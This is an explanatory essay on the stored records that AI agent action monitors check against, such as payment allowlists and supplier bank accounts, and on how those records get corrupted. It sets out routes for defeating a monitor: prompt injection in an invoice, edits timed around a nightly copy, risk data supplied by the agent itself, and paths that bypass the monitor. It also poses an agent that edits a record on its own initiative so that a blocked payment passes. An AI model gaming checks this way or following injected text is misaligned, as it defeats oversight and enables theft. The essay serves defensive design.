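# The records that AI agent monitors check against, and who can corrupt them

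## What an action monitor compares actions with

An action monitor is software, or a person, that allows, blocks or escalates an AI agent's action before it takes effect. The monitor usually decides by checking the action against stored records, such as a list of permitted commands, a spending limit, a manager's approval of the job, or the bank account a company has on file for a supplier. These records are the monitor's reference data. If someone falsifies them, the monitor can approve a wrong action while working as designed, so checking its code for bugs won't reveal the problem.

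An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing actions and reading their results. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a structured request, called a tool call, which names a function and fills in the details (pay this supplier, this amount, into this account). The software around the model runs the function and returns the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly, as any request from a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, send or act on information, which includes reading a mailbox as well as sending money. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

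The monitor sits between the tool call and its execution. Surapani and colleagues argue for a fresh decision at that point for every call, instead of one broad credential issued to the agent at the start. They reason that authentication only establishes who is asking, and the agent also needs authorization for this particular action, for this task and on this person's behalf. For example, an agent with a verified identity may not be authorized to pay a given account.

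The monitor's verdict depends on three things: the proposed action *a*, the rule *R* and the reference data *D*. In symbols,

verdict = *R*(*a*, *D*).

Thorough testing of *R* can show that the monitor computes the right verdict from whatever *D* contains. It can't show that *D* is true.

### One payment, approved twice

The example throughout is an invented company with 4,000 suppliers. It makes 2,500 payments a month and changes the bank details of 60 suppliers a month. An agent reads incoming invoices and proposes payments. The company keeps its supplier records in a vendor master file, which includes the bank account that receives each supplier's payments. The monitor allows a proposed payment if its account matches the one on file for that supplier. Otherwise, it blocks the payment and calls a person.

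In March a packaging supplier sends an invoice for 48,000 euros, payable to an account ending in 4471. The agent proposes the payment. The monitor looks up the supplier's account on record, finds that it also ends in 4471, and allows the payment. This check is a good defense against lookalike invoices that name a different account. If a forger had sent one with an account ending in 9026, the monitor would have blocked the payment.

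In April someone changes one field in the master file, so that the supplier's account now ends in 9026. An invoice for 48,000 euros arrives naming that account. The agent proposes the payment, the monitor approves it because the account matches the file, and the money goes to a thief. The rule and the code are the same as in March, and the log records a successful match both times. The monitor also blocks the real supplier's invoice, which asks for payment to 4471.

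Many monitors fail closed, meaning that they refuse an action when a record is missing, unreadable or in doubt. That default doesn't help with the April record, which is present, readable and apparently in order. The company can't simply freeze the file either, because it makes 60 changes a month and nearly all of them may be honest. That is 720 changes a year, enough to affect up to 18% of its suppliers. The check on 2,500 monthly payments is therefore only as reliable as the handling of those 60 monthly edits, which happens elsewhere and is probably overseen by people who don't think of themselves as running a security system.

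### The parts of an access-control system

Access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, has standard names for the four parts of an authorization system. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes authorization as evaluating attributes against a policy. Attributes are facts about the person asking, the thing they want to use, the operation and sometimes the circumstances.

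| Part | What happens there | In the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Policy enforcement point | The system intercepts the request and carries out the verdict | A gateway in front of the payment tool |
| Policy decision point | The system works out the verdict | The program that compares the two account numbers |
| Policy information point | The decision point gets its facts | The lookup in the vendor master file |
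| Policy administration point | People write and change the rules | The screen on which the finance department sets the matching rule |

An action monitor, as used here, both decides whether to allow an action and enforces that decision. The rules it applies are kept in a policy store, which people edit through the administration point.

The information point usually retrieves facts that originate in other systems. NIST's *policy information point* glossary entry defines it as the retrieval source for the data that a decision requires. *Minimal vs Fully Qualified Access Requests* (Windley, 2023) works through a request by an employee, Alice, to approve transaction 123. The decision point needs Alice's job title, department and approval limit, which the information point fetches from the human-resources system, and the transaction's owner and amount, which come from the finance system. Both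 systems are upstream sources, meaning systems from which a record is copied or updated. Anyone who can raise Alice's limit in the human-resources system can widen what the monitor approves without tampering with the monitor itself.

The four-part scheme includes an administration point for rules but not for facts. Human-resources, finance and purchasing staff administer the facts in their own systems and for their own purposes. One company may keep an allowlist, which names the tools, commands, addresses or recipients an agent is allowed to use, as a rule in the policy store, while another keeps it as a fact in a database. When judging a monitor, who can edit the list matters much more than whether it is stored as a rule or a fact.

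### Whether "tamper-proof" covers the data

The idea of a monitor that checks every action is half a century older than today's agents. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might attack it from within. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program, and allows only those permitted by a list of what the user may do. The list can be a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells.

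Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus themselves, and have to meet the other two requirements.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a mechanism that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

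These requirements are demanding. Anderson compared them with a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system could not substitute for the check because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify.

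The second requirement seems to protect the list as well as the mechanism that reads it. The first volume leaves some doubt, because Anderson defines the mechanism there as a combination of hardware and software, but the companion volume supports this reading. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) notes that an attacker may directly target the file that lists the authorized users, and counts both the stored authorizations and the programs that alter them as security-sensitive parts of the system. Anderson expected authorizations to change often, and therefore thought the programs for maintaining them would probably belong inside the kernel, the small protected core of the system.

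Five years later, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Kenneth Biba, placed the monitor's policy in a database and extended the ban on outside modification to the kernel's databases as well as its procedures. It also listed the kernel's use of outside data as a separate threat, present even if nobody modifies the kernel. It recommended that the kernel use no outside data except the arguments of a request, which the kernel must validate.

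A payment monitor can't follow that advice, because it has to check payments against a file that other people maintain. On the better reading of the 1970s work, "tamper-proof" does cover data, but only data that the designers managed to bring inside the protected boundary, and the vendor master file is normally outside it. Whoever builds the monitor has to either protect the file as strongly as the monitor itself or treat it as an outside input that may be false.

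A recent design for AI agents shows how easy this distinction is to overlook. Tannenbaum (2026), in *AEGIS Reference Monitor Model*, applies Anderson's requirements to agents and extends tamper resistance to some data: policies need a valid signature, few parties may write to the registry of what each agent can do, and audit records cannot be changed. These controls are sensible, but the verdict also depends on "contextual risk inputs", and none of the listed tamper-resistance controls is specific to them. The design also requires that the same inputs always produce the same decision, so that testers can replay old cases, which means that the monitor would approve the theft again in a replay of the April payment.

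### Two models of integrity

Biba's report is better known for its general rules about who may change what. It gives every active party, such as a person's program, and every stored object an integrity level. Under the strictest of its policies, a program may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the program's, and may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than the program's. A program also may not call a higher-level program to do the work for it. Together these rules guarantee that information never flows from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs and files it passes through. In the invented company, invoices from outside would rank low and the master file high. An agent that reads invoices would have to run at the low level, so it could neither edit the master file nor call a high-level program that edits it. MITRE concedes that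 the guarantee is only as good as the levels people assign, and the report warns that the policy will be too cumbersome for some environments. It would be too cumbersome for this company, because a supplier's request to change its bank details comes from outside and so, on a strict reading, could never reach the master file.

David Clark and David Wilson took up that commercial problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their model, users never edit protected data directly. They run certified procedures, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. A procedure that takes in unverified input must either turn it into valid data or reject it. The model also separates duties so that no one person can carry out a sensitive change alone. For the master file, one clerk might enter a new account number and another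 approve it after checking with the supplier. Every procedure writes to an append-only log, where nobody can remove or alter an old entry unnoticed. Clark and Wilson add a second kind of procedure, which tests whether the stored data are still valid, as an auditor does by checking the books against the world outside. This test bears most directly on the April theft, because two clerks can follow the procedure exactly and still enter a thief's account if both rely on the same forged letter.

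### Who might corrupt a record

Four kinds of corrupter could have changed the field in April. Each needs a write path, which is any chain of steps that lets a person, program or agent change a record, directly or through another system.

- An outsider can act on the record. A thief writes to the accounts department in the supplier's name and asks it to update the bank details, as happens in real payment thefts, or breaks into the system that holds the file.
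- An outsider can act through the agent. The invoice contains a line telling the agent to update the supplier's account before paying. This is prompt injection: text in material the agent reads, which the agent follows as an instruction.
- An insider can do it. An employee who maintains the file as part of the job enters a friend's account number.
- The agent can do it on its own initiative. The monitor blocks a payment over a mismatch, the agent still has the task of paying the invoice, and it has permission to edit the file, so it makes the two numbers agree.

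Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", an old name for a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An attacker who has no right to edit the record gets the agent, which does, to edit it. Removing the agent's right to edit prevents this and also stops the agent from making the same edit on its own. It doesn't protect the record against a forged letter or a dishonest employee.

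In the third and fourth cases, whoever corrupts the record already has access to it. Anderson called someone in this position a "malicious user", as distinct from an external attacker, who must first gain access, and chose the term partly to avoid arguments about motive. An agent with edit rights is in the same category as the employee. It need not intend harm, and its own account of its work might even make the edit look helpful. In the log, an edit that the agent made on its own initiative may look identical to one that an injected instruction caused, since both carry the agent's credentials. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know what the agent had read beforehand.

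### False records and unseen actions

A false record is a different failure from an action that never reaches the monitor. Suppose the agent has a password for the bank's website and sends the 48,000 euros from there instead of through the payment tool. Even a correct master file would not help, because nothing would check the payment against it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, identified 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. They worked out that five of these bypass every type of control they considered except one in the operating system's kernel, though their tests exercised only four of the 15. They count an action as "checked" if it reaches the control, whether or not the control decides correctly, so even full coverage by their measure would not have prevented the April theft.

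The monitor's log helps distinguish the two failures. An approval for the theft suggests a problem with the records or the rule, while a missing entry suggests that the theft took a path around the monitor. The two can also occur together. If the agent edits the master file through a path the monitor doesn't cover, and then proposes the payment through one it does cover, the log will show only an ordinary payment to the account on file.

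## Listing the records a check depends on

To protect a monitor's reference data, its owner first needs a list of what that data is. The written rule is a poor guide, because the code may also read settings, default values and stored copies that the rule doesn't mention. A practical way to make the list is to take one action that the monitor has allowed and work backwards from the verdict:

1. Write down every fact the verdict used. Read the rule and the code, then run the same case again and record every lookup the monitor makes.
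2. For each fact, name the store the monitor reads and the key it uses to find the right entry, such as a supplier number.
3. Name the upstream source, and keep going until the trail reaches a person, a document or a measurement.
4. List every cached copy between the source and the monitor, and how often each one refreshes.

The next step is to repeat this with other kinds of action until a new one adds no rows. The key used to find a record, here the supplier number, belongs on the list because a true record about the wrong supplier can mislead the monitor as badly as a false one. If the agent's request gives another firm's supplier number, the monitor will compare the payment with that firm's account.

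Suppose the invented company tightens its rule after the April theft. The monitor now allows a payment only if the account matches the file, the amount matches an open purchase order and is below the agent's limit of 50,000 euros, a manager has approved the payment if it is above 25,000 euros, the agent has not edited supplier records earlier in the same job, and the log shows no earlier payment of the same invoice. The packaging supplier sends another invoice for 48,000 euros. The table traces the facts used to approve it.

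| Fact | Where the monitor reads it | Upstream source | Copies and refresh time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's account | The gateway's copy of the vendor master file | A bank-details form from the supplier, typed in by a clerk | The gateway copies the file at 02:00 each night |
| Purchase order | Purchasing system | The buyer who placed the order | None; the monitor asks each time |
| Agent's payment limit | Policy store | A decision by the finance director | The gateway reloads it every five minutes |
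| Tool allowlist | Settings file on the gateway | The engineering team's code repository | Changes with each software release |
| Approver's role | Company directory | Human-resources system | The directory updates hourly |
| Approval of this payment | Approval tool | A manager's click | None; the monitor asks each time |
| Policy text | Policy store | The finance department's written policy | The gateway reloads it every five minutes |
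| Agent's earlier steps | The monitor's record of the job | Tool calls that pass through the gateway | Updates when a step finishes |
| Earlier payments | Payment log | The gateway's entries and the bank's confirmations | Confirmations arrive the next morning |
| Amount, account and supplier number | The agent's request | The supplier's invoice, as the agent read it | None |

The verdict depended on one stored fact in March and now depends on nine. The extra conditions stop several kinds of mistake, but only the first row determines whether the destination account is the supplier's. If the April invoice had copied the details of a genuine order, it could have met every other condition and the money would still have gone to the thief. It helps to note beside each row what a false value would let through, because a long list of checks can mislead readers about how many of them would catch a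 particular fraud.

### Copies and delays

The gateway checks payments against the nightly copy in the first row, so a thief with access to the master file could change a supplier's account at 01:55 and restore it at 02:05. The master file would look correct all day, while the gateway approved payments against the false copy until the next night. Someone who reviewed only the file's current contents could miss the cause of a theft among the company's 120 or so payments per working day. The delay also affects the roughly three honest changes the company makes each day, because the monitor will block any invoice that uses a supplier's new account before the next nightly copy.

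Reading the master file live would remove that copy but might leave a time-of-check gap, a period between checking a record and acting on it when the record can change. Suppose the monitor approves a payment at noon, someone edits the master file at three, and the payment tool sends the payment at five. The edit has no effect if the tool pays the account number in the approved request. But if the tool looks up the account again at five, the company may pay an account that the monitor never checked. The inventory should therefore cover the tool's lookups as well as the monitor's.

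With these details in place, the owner can go on to find who can write to each store, including the copies.

### How policy engines get their facts

Most rows in the table are lookups in ordinary business systems. Agent monitors also need facts that no business system holds, such as what the agent has read so far and whether that material influenced the current request. Recent designs get these facts in different ways, so their verdicts depend on different things.

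A monitor can record the agent's history as a graph. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor outside the agent that applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. FORGE keeps a provenance graph whose nodes are messages, tool calls and results, and whose edges link each event to later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE combines the relevant part of the graph with details of the action and the identity and roles of whoever is responsible, which it derives from validated credentials. Rules can also use domain facts, such as file classifications and approvals. One example rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. The invented company could use a similar rule to block a payment if an invoice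 had influenced an earlier change to the supplier's bank details.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts it receives faithfully describe the events, dependencies and identities that the policy uses. An unnecessary edge in the graph may block a harmless action, but if an edge is missing, the rule is checked against an incomplete history.

The effect of a missing fact depends on how the rule is written, because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If a rule denies protected calls that have no approval, losing the approval record blocks the call. If a rule denies emails influenced by untrusted text, and nobody has labeled the text as untrusted, the rule doesn't apply and the email may go out. Each row of the inventory should show whether a missing record would block the action (fail closed) or could let it through (fail open),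 because the same monitor can do both.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, adding a FORGE provenance policy to a simpler defense reduced the share of successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the components that record the graph can be trusted, so these figures don't measure how the monitor performs when its facts are wrong.

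Another approach is to keep a running summary across all of an organization's agents. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write each policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where *A* is the agent's registered identity, *P* is the steps it has taken, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared ledger. The result is the probability that the action violates the policy. For each active task, the ledger records the highest sensitivity of any data touched, the information barriers involved, and any delegation to other agents. A bank could use it to keep confidential deal data held by its advisers away from its traders, even when the data passes between two agents that each have permission for their own step.

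The ledger is only useful if someone has labeled the data correctly and the entries arrive in time. The engine updates it after a step completes. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation in which agents running at the same time may briefly see different versions of the ledger, and they accept that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. They report no experiments, so there is no estimate of how often the engine would miss violations.

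*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a monitor for agents that type commands into a computer. The monitor keeps a security label for every file and network address, a label for whatever the agent has read, and the agent's current privilege level. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and denies the second, because copying the inventory also transferred its "sensitive" label to the report. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer over the file system, tracks its requests to the operating system, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them.

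Tether's verdicts depend heavily on the labels people set at the start. The example labels the inventory sensitive and every other file public, so a second sensitive file that people forgot to label would count as public. In their tests, Sistla and colleagues set the labels and allowlists for each task from its description. The verdicts also depend on Tether correctly inferring what each command did. Early versions missed some cases, such as hard links, which give one file several names, and an attacking agent succeeded in 40% of attempts. After two rounds of fixes, the rate was zero. On recorded agent runs whose actions it could trace and model, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 benign runs. The researchers also proved that their policy has certain safety properties, but the proofs assume the labels and inferred actions are correct.

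A language model can also supply the facts a check uses. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a program, and a verifier tries to prove that if the stated conditions hold before the program runs, the promised conditions hold afterwards. At runtime, another model call reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in the program's arguments, a step the proof doesn't cover.

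An example in the instructions for VeriGuard's policy-writing model shows how a fact can enter a check without a source. The input is a request to email alex@example.com and a person called Dona, with no address for Dona, but the example output lists dona@example.com as a recipient. If the policy allowed only company addresses, the verified program would be checking a guess. VeriGuard stopped every attack in the main results on Agent Security Bench, with each of four language models, so this weakness caused no measured failure there. The inventory still needs a row for the extraction step, because Miculicich and colleagues have proved less about the whole check than about the rule.

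A payment monitor built on any of these designs would still need the master file to confirm that account 4471 belongs to the packaging supplier, because it can't establish that from the agent's behavior.

### Facts supplied by the party under inspection

The agent itself supplies the last row of the inventory. That is acceptable for the amount and the account if the payment tool sends exactly that amount to exactly that account, because a false number in the request then changes the payment that the monitor examines. A field saying that a manager had approved the payment would be different. The tool doesn't act on that field, so the agent could write anything there without changing where the money goes.

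*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of flaw in the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design that lets shopping agents buy things for people. The protocol relies on mandates, signed records of what a user has authorized. A credential provider verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential, and the merchant's payment processor makes further checks before settling the payment. Both also use fraud-risk information, which travels with the mandate in a field called *risk_data*.

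In the protocol's reference implementation, the shopping agent fills in that field and can change it, so the agent writes its own risk assessment. No verifier checks where the values came from or whether anyone has altered them. A person with a stolen card who runs their own shopping agent can therefore influence the decision to ask the cardholder for further proof. The fraud doesn't require a forged mandate, so the signatures remain valid, and the verifiers apply their rules correctly to the values the agent supplied.

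As a remedy, Aviv and colleagues propose that verifiers accept risk data only inside the signed payment mandate or in a signed statement that the mandate refers to. Verifiers would also reject data that is not in a registered format or does not come from an authorized source, such as the trusted screen on which the user approves purchases. The shopping agent would not be allowed to attach the data as an editable field.

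The requirement about the source is essential because, when the user isn't present, the protocol lets the shopping agent sign the final mandate with its own key, within limits the user approved earlier. A signature on risk data in that mandate could prove that nobody had changed the data since the agent signed it, but not that the data was true.

The researchers rated this flaw among the eight most serious of the 48 threats they identified. They demonstrated it on their own testbed because no complete public deployment existed. Their work therefore shows a weakness in the design and its reference code, but not how often thieves could exploit it in practice. Their scanner results also give some support to starting an inventory from the code. In one test setup, a check of source code and settings found the flaw in all five runs, and live probes found it in four. A language model that compared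 the specifications of the different roles never found it.

### When a correct record doesn't reach the check

A record can be correct where it is stored and still be missing when the decision is made. Conventional software can detect a failed lookup and fail closed. But a language model receives only the text that other software assembles for it, so if that text leaves out a policy, the omission may be undetectable from the model's input.

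*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of loss. Suppose that, at the start of a long job, a manager tells the company's agent to hold the packaging supplier's invoices until the warehouse confirms delivery.

- **Eviction:** after a few hundred invoices, the software drops the oldest messages to make room, including the instruction.
- **Weakening:** the software summarizes the early messages, and the instruction becomes "check deliveries where appropriate", which permits payments that the manager had forbidden.
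- **Misbinding:** the words "this supplier" survive, but they now appear to refer to a different supplier in a later message.

The study covers the agent's context, not a separate monitor's. A monitor that runs fixed code against its own policy store avoids this failure, but a language model monitor may not if similar software selects and shortens what it reads.

To test how policies disappear, Santos-Grueiro replayed the recorded lengths of real agent histories under controlled pressure. The histories came from two agent frameworks: 1,672 snapshots from AutoGen on customer-service tasks and 324 from OpenHands on five programming tasks. The replay placed the policy either in a protected part of the context or in an early message, and then varied

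ρ = tokens of ordinary data ÷ tokens of space available for that data,

where tokens are the units of text that a model reads. The space available is what remains after the system instructions, tool descriptions, final request, policies and room for an answer. Once ρ exceeds 1, the data no longer fits.

The protected policy survived at every pressure tested, from 0.5 to 3. A policy in an early message survived much less often, and how often depended on how the software managed its context. With AutoGen's token limit, it survived in 15% of snapshots at a pressure of 0.5 and in none from 0.75 upwards. Two OpenHands methods preserved it completely up to 0.75 and lost or weakened it in every case from 1 upwards.

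A separate test used artificial histories modeled on five types of agent software. Cutting off old text or replacing it with a running summary caused no failures when everything fit, but failed in 7 of 10 cases of moderate overflow and all 10 cases of severe overflow. Repeating the applicable policies word for word, or keeping them in a fixed position, preserved them in every case.

These results show what happens under pressure but give little evidence of how often that pressure occurs. None of the original AutoGen or OpenHands histories overflowed. The highest recorded pressure was 0.044 for AutoGen and 0.113 for OpenHands, far below the point at which data stops fitting.

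Losing the policy also didn't lead to any unsafe proposals in the most controlled test, which covered 90 runs with five models. But the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, which is probably the more relevant number. If those 20 runs were independent, a true unsafe-proposal rate of 14% would still produce none about one time in 20. The tool descriptions also hinted at the policy in every run, which may have helped the models act safely without it. In a less controlled supplementary test, some models did propose forbidden disclosures of documents when the policy was absent. There is good evidence that ordinary context management can lose a policy, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the loss is.

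The design advice is fairly easy to follow. Software should keep trusted policies in a reserved space where ordinary messages can't displace them, and refer to the subject of each policy by a fixed identifier instead of a phrase such as "this supplier". Before calling the model, it should check that all applicable policies fit, and stop if they don't. A separate monitor should then check the proposed action against the original policies, because a model can still propose something forbidden after reading the rule.

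In a test of 48 cases, a system that repeated the applicable policies as best it could ran the model with some of them missing in 25. When the system first checked whether the policies fit, it stopped in those 25 cases. Santos-Grueiro's more elaborate design, ControlCapsule, showed no measured advantage over this combination of repeating and checking. The invented company should therefore put the manager's instruction in the policy store under the supplier's number, which adds another row to the inventory.

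### Signs of an incomplete list

The clearest sign of a problem is a fact whose source nobody can name. The finance department might say that it never chose the 50,000-euro limit, while the engineers say they copied it from an old settings file. Until someone finds out who chose the limit, nobody can tell whether the current value is right. An entry is also suspect if its only source is "the agent" or "the model", as with the guessed email address in VeriGuard's example.

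Even a careful list can omit something obvious. Kaptein and colleagues tabulate the inputs to eight example policies, a useful format for a first draft. For a policy that forbids an agent to act outside permitted hours, they list only the agent's identity, but the policy also depends on the current time. Anyone who can set the monitor's clock could change the verdict without touching the agent's registration, so the clock needs its own row.

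Replaying old decisions can expose other gaps. The owner recomputes a sample of past verdicts from the listed records alone, using the values and rule version in force at the time. If a result differs, either the monitor used something that isn't on the list or one of the saved values is wrong. Matching results are weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the replay wouldn't reveal an unlisted setting that stayed the same throughout the sample.

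Removing records in a test copy of the system also helps find gaps in the inventory. Suppose the inventory lists the purchasing system as a source the monitor consults for every payment, and the owner disconnects it. If the monitor keeps approving invoices that need a purchase order, it must be using a cached copy or a default that is missing from the inventory.

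## Working out who can change each record

The inventory traces how a record got its current value, but a different value might get in by another route. When the invented company traced the packaging supplier's account, it found that account 4471 had entered the vendor master file through a form and a clerk. The trace would not have shown a second route that nobody had used for this supplier.

Suppose the company took away the agent's right to edit the master file after the April theft. The company also runs a supplier portal, a website where suppliers keep their own addresses and bank details, and at 01:00 each night a program copies changed profiles into the master file. The agent has a support login for the portal so that it can correct addresses, but that login can edit every field in a profile, including the bank account. A list of everyone with write permission on the master file would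 include the clerks and the copying program but not the agent, even though the agent can change the file by editing a profile before the nightly copy.

Each of these permissions looks reasonable by itself. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this kind of risk, because an agent can read from one system, write to another and trigger a process in a third. The company therefore has to look for whole write paths, and a practical way to find them is to draw the permissions as a graph and search it backwards.

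### Drawing the graph

The nodes are people, agents, accounts and records. An account is a login or a program's identity, and it gets its own node because several people may be able to use it. Groups of outsiders, such as everyone who can email an invoice, count as people. Each arrow runs from whoever has influence to whatever they can influence, and has one of four labels:

- *Can write*: a person, agent or account can change the record.
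- *Can act as*: someone can use the account, for example because they know its password or can reset it.
- *Can grant rights to*: someone can give out permission to write the record, or can widen what an account may do.
- *Feeds*: the contents of one record end up in another, or in front of a person or agent who acts on them.

A nightly copy is a *feeds* arrow, and so is an invoice that an agent reads, because the invoice may carry a prompt injection. The arrow between two agents should usually run both ways. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats every configured channel between agents as two-way, because an agent that only delegates work still reads what comes back.

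Surapani and colleagues keep authority and information in separate graphs and evaluate them together when an agent makes a tool call. A search for write paths has to cross between the two graphs, because an invoice (information) can influence an agent that holds a login (authority). The labels keep authority and information distinct within a single graph.

Permission settings will show most arrows of the first three kinds. *Feeds* arrows are harder to find because they come from scheduled jobs, import scripts and people's habits, so someone will probably have to ask each record's owner what updates it. It helps to record beside each arrow how we know it exists. *FAVA* (2026), a system for checking agents' permissions, labels every edge in its graph with the evidence for it and whether it was observed, taken from a policy or inferred. FAVA's guarantee that forbidden data can't reach a forbidden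 destination covers only the graph it examines. The backward search has the same limit, because it can't follow arrows that are missing from the graph.

### Searching backwards from a record

The search takes five steps:

1. Start a list with one record, preferably the copy that the monitor reads.
2. Find every arrow that points to something on the list, and add whatever is at its other end.
3. Where someone can grant rights, draw the new arrows that those grants could create. One node can stand for all the new accounts an administrator could open.
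4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass adds nothing.
5. Delete the arrows on which a person makes an effective check, and search again. Anyone still on the list can change the record without passing such a check.

The table shows part of the company's graph.

| From | Arrow | To |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor master file | feeds, at 02:00 | Gateway's copy |
| Gateway engineers | can write | Gateway's copy |
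| Clerks' accounts | can write | Vendor master file |
| Finance system administrator | can grant rights to | Vendor master file |
| Portal profile | feeds, at 01:00 | Vendor master file |
| Clerks | can act as | Clerks' accounts |
| Help desk | can act as, by resetting passwords | Clerks' accounts |
| Agent's support login | can write | Portal profile |
| Supplier's login | can write | Portal profile |
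| Bank-details form | feeds, after a phone call to the supplier | Clerks |
| Agent | can act as | Agent's support login |
| Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox | can act as, by resetting the password | Supplier's login |
| Invoice mailbox | feeds | Agent |
| Anyone | can write | Bank-details form |
| Anyone | can write | Invoice mailbox |

The first pass starts from the gateway's copy and adds the master file and the gateway engineers. The second adds the clerks' accounts, the finance system administrator and the portal profile. The third adds the clerks, the help desk and both portal logins. The fourth adds the agent, the bank-details form and whoever controls the supplier's mailbox. The fifth adds the invoice mailbox and anyone, through the form.

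It isn't alarming in itself that "anyone" is on the list. A company that lets suppliers change their bank details has to accept requests from outside, so what matters is which checks those requests must pass. Here a clerk phones the supplier on a known number before typing in a form. For step 5, the company deletes the arrow from the form to the clerks and repeats the search. "Anyone" is still on the list, now by this path:

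anyone → invoice mailbox → agent → agent's support login → portal profile → vendor master file → gateway's copy

No person checks a new account number as it passes from the supplier portal to the payment gateway. On Monday afternoon, a thief could send an invoice with a hidden instruction that gets the agent to change the account number in the supplier's profile on the portal. The master file would take the new number at 01:00, and the gateway would copy it at 02:00. On Tuesday morning, the thief could send a forged invoice that copies a genuine order, and its account number would match the gateway's copy. The company's tightened rule would not block the payment, because it applies only if the agent edited supplier records earlier in the same job, and the agent made this edit in Monday's job.

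The company can also use the graph to test a fix before making it. If the support login loses access to the bank field, the agent and the people who send it invoices drop off the second list. Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox stays on it, because they can reset the supplier's password and change the bank account on the portal, and the clerk phones only about changes that arrive by form.

Some people on the list may not be able to change the record. For instance, if a change needs two clerks, an arrow from each overstates what either can do alone. The owner can note such conditions beside the arrows and check those paths by hand.

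### Why an exact answer can be impossible

The search would be exact if permissions never changed, but owners share files, administrators open accounts and programs pass rights to other programs. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can work out in advance what access such changes could give.

"Protection in Operating Systems" starts from a table of who may do what, like Anderson's, and adds a fixed set of commands that can change it. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells. If they are, it performs a short series of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. A starting table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can enter that right in a cell that didn't have it just before.

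Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. They showed that a table of permissions can simulate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the table stands for a cell of the tape, and each row "owns" the next, which keeps the cells in order. A right that a row holds over itself represents the symbol in that cell, and another represents the machine's state and position. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new row whenever the machine needs more tape. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always decide whether this right leaks could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

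Some individual systems also have no algorithm that can decide safety for all of their starting tables. Harrison and colleagues noted that this is because a single set of commands can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine.

Particular systems may well have provable answers about permissions. The paper gives an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one operation, but calls that case unrealistic (in such a system, one command can't both create a file and make its creator the owner). If commands can't create anything, safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which means that no known algorithm stays fast as the cases grow. The fact that real computers are finite therefore doesn't guarantee a practical way to check safety.

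In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that a more restricted system can have a fast answer. Their approach became known as the take-grant model. It represents permissions as a graph, much like the one above, and allows only four kinds of change, which Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out:

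- **Take:** if *x* has the "take" right over *y*, *x* can acquire any right that *y* has over something else.
- **Grant:** if *x* has the "grant" right over *y*, *x* can give *y* any right that *x* has over something else.
- **Create:** *x* can make a new node and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove:** *x* can give up rights that it holds.

Because these rules never change, the starting graph determines whether *x* can gain a right over *z*. Someone must already hold that right, and a suitable chain of take and grant arrows must connect the holder to *x*. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though users can create any number of new nodes.

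Bishop also describes rules for how information can move without any change in rights. Under the "pass" rule, if *y* can read *z* and write to *x*, information can flow from *z* to *x*. The company's agent reads the invoice mailbox and writes to the portal, so information can flow from the mailbox to the portal. Another linear-time test in the model checks whether someone can *steal* a right, meaning obtain it without any of its original holders giving it away. Step 5 of the backward search serves a similar purpose by separating changes that somebody has knowingly allowed from changes that nobody has examined.

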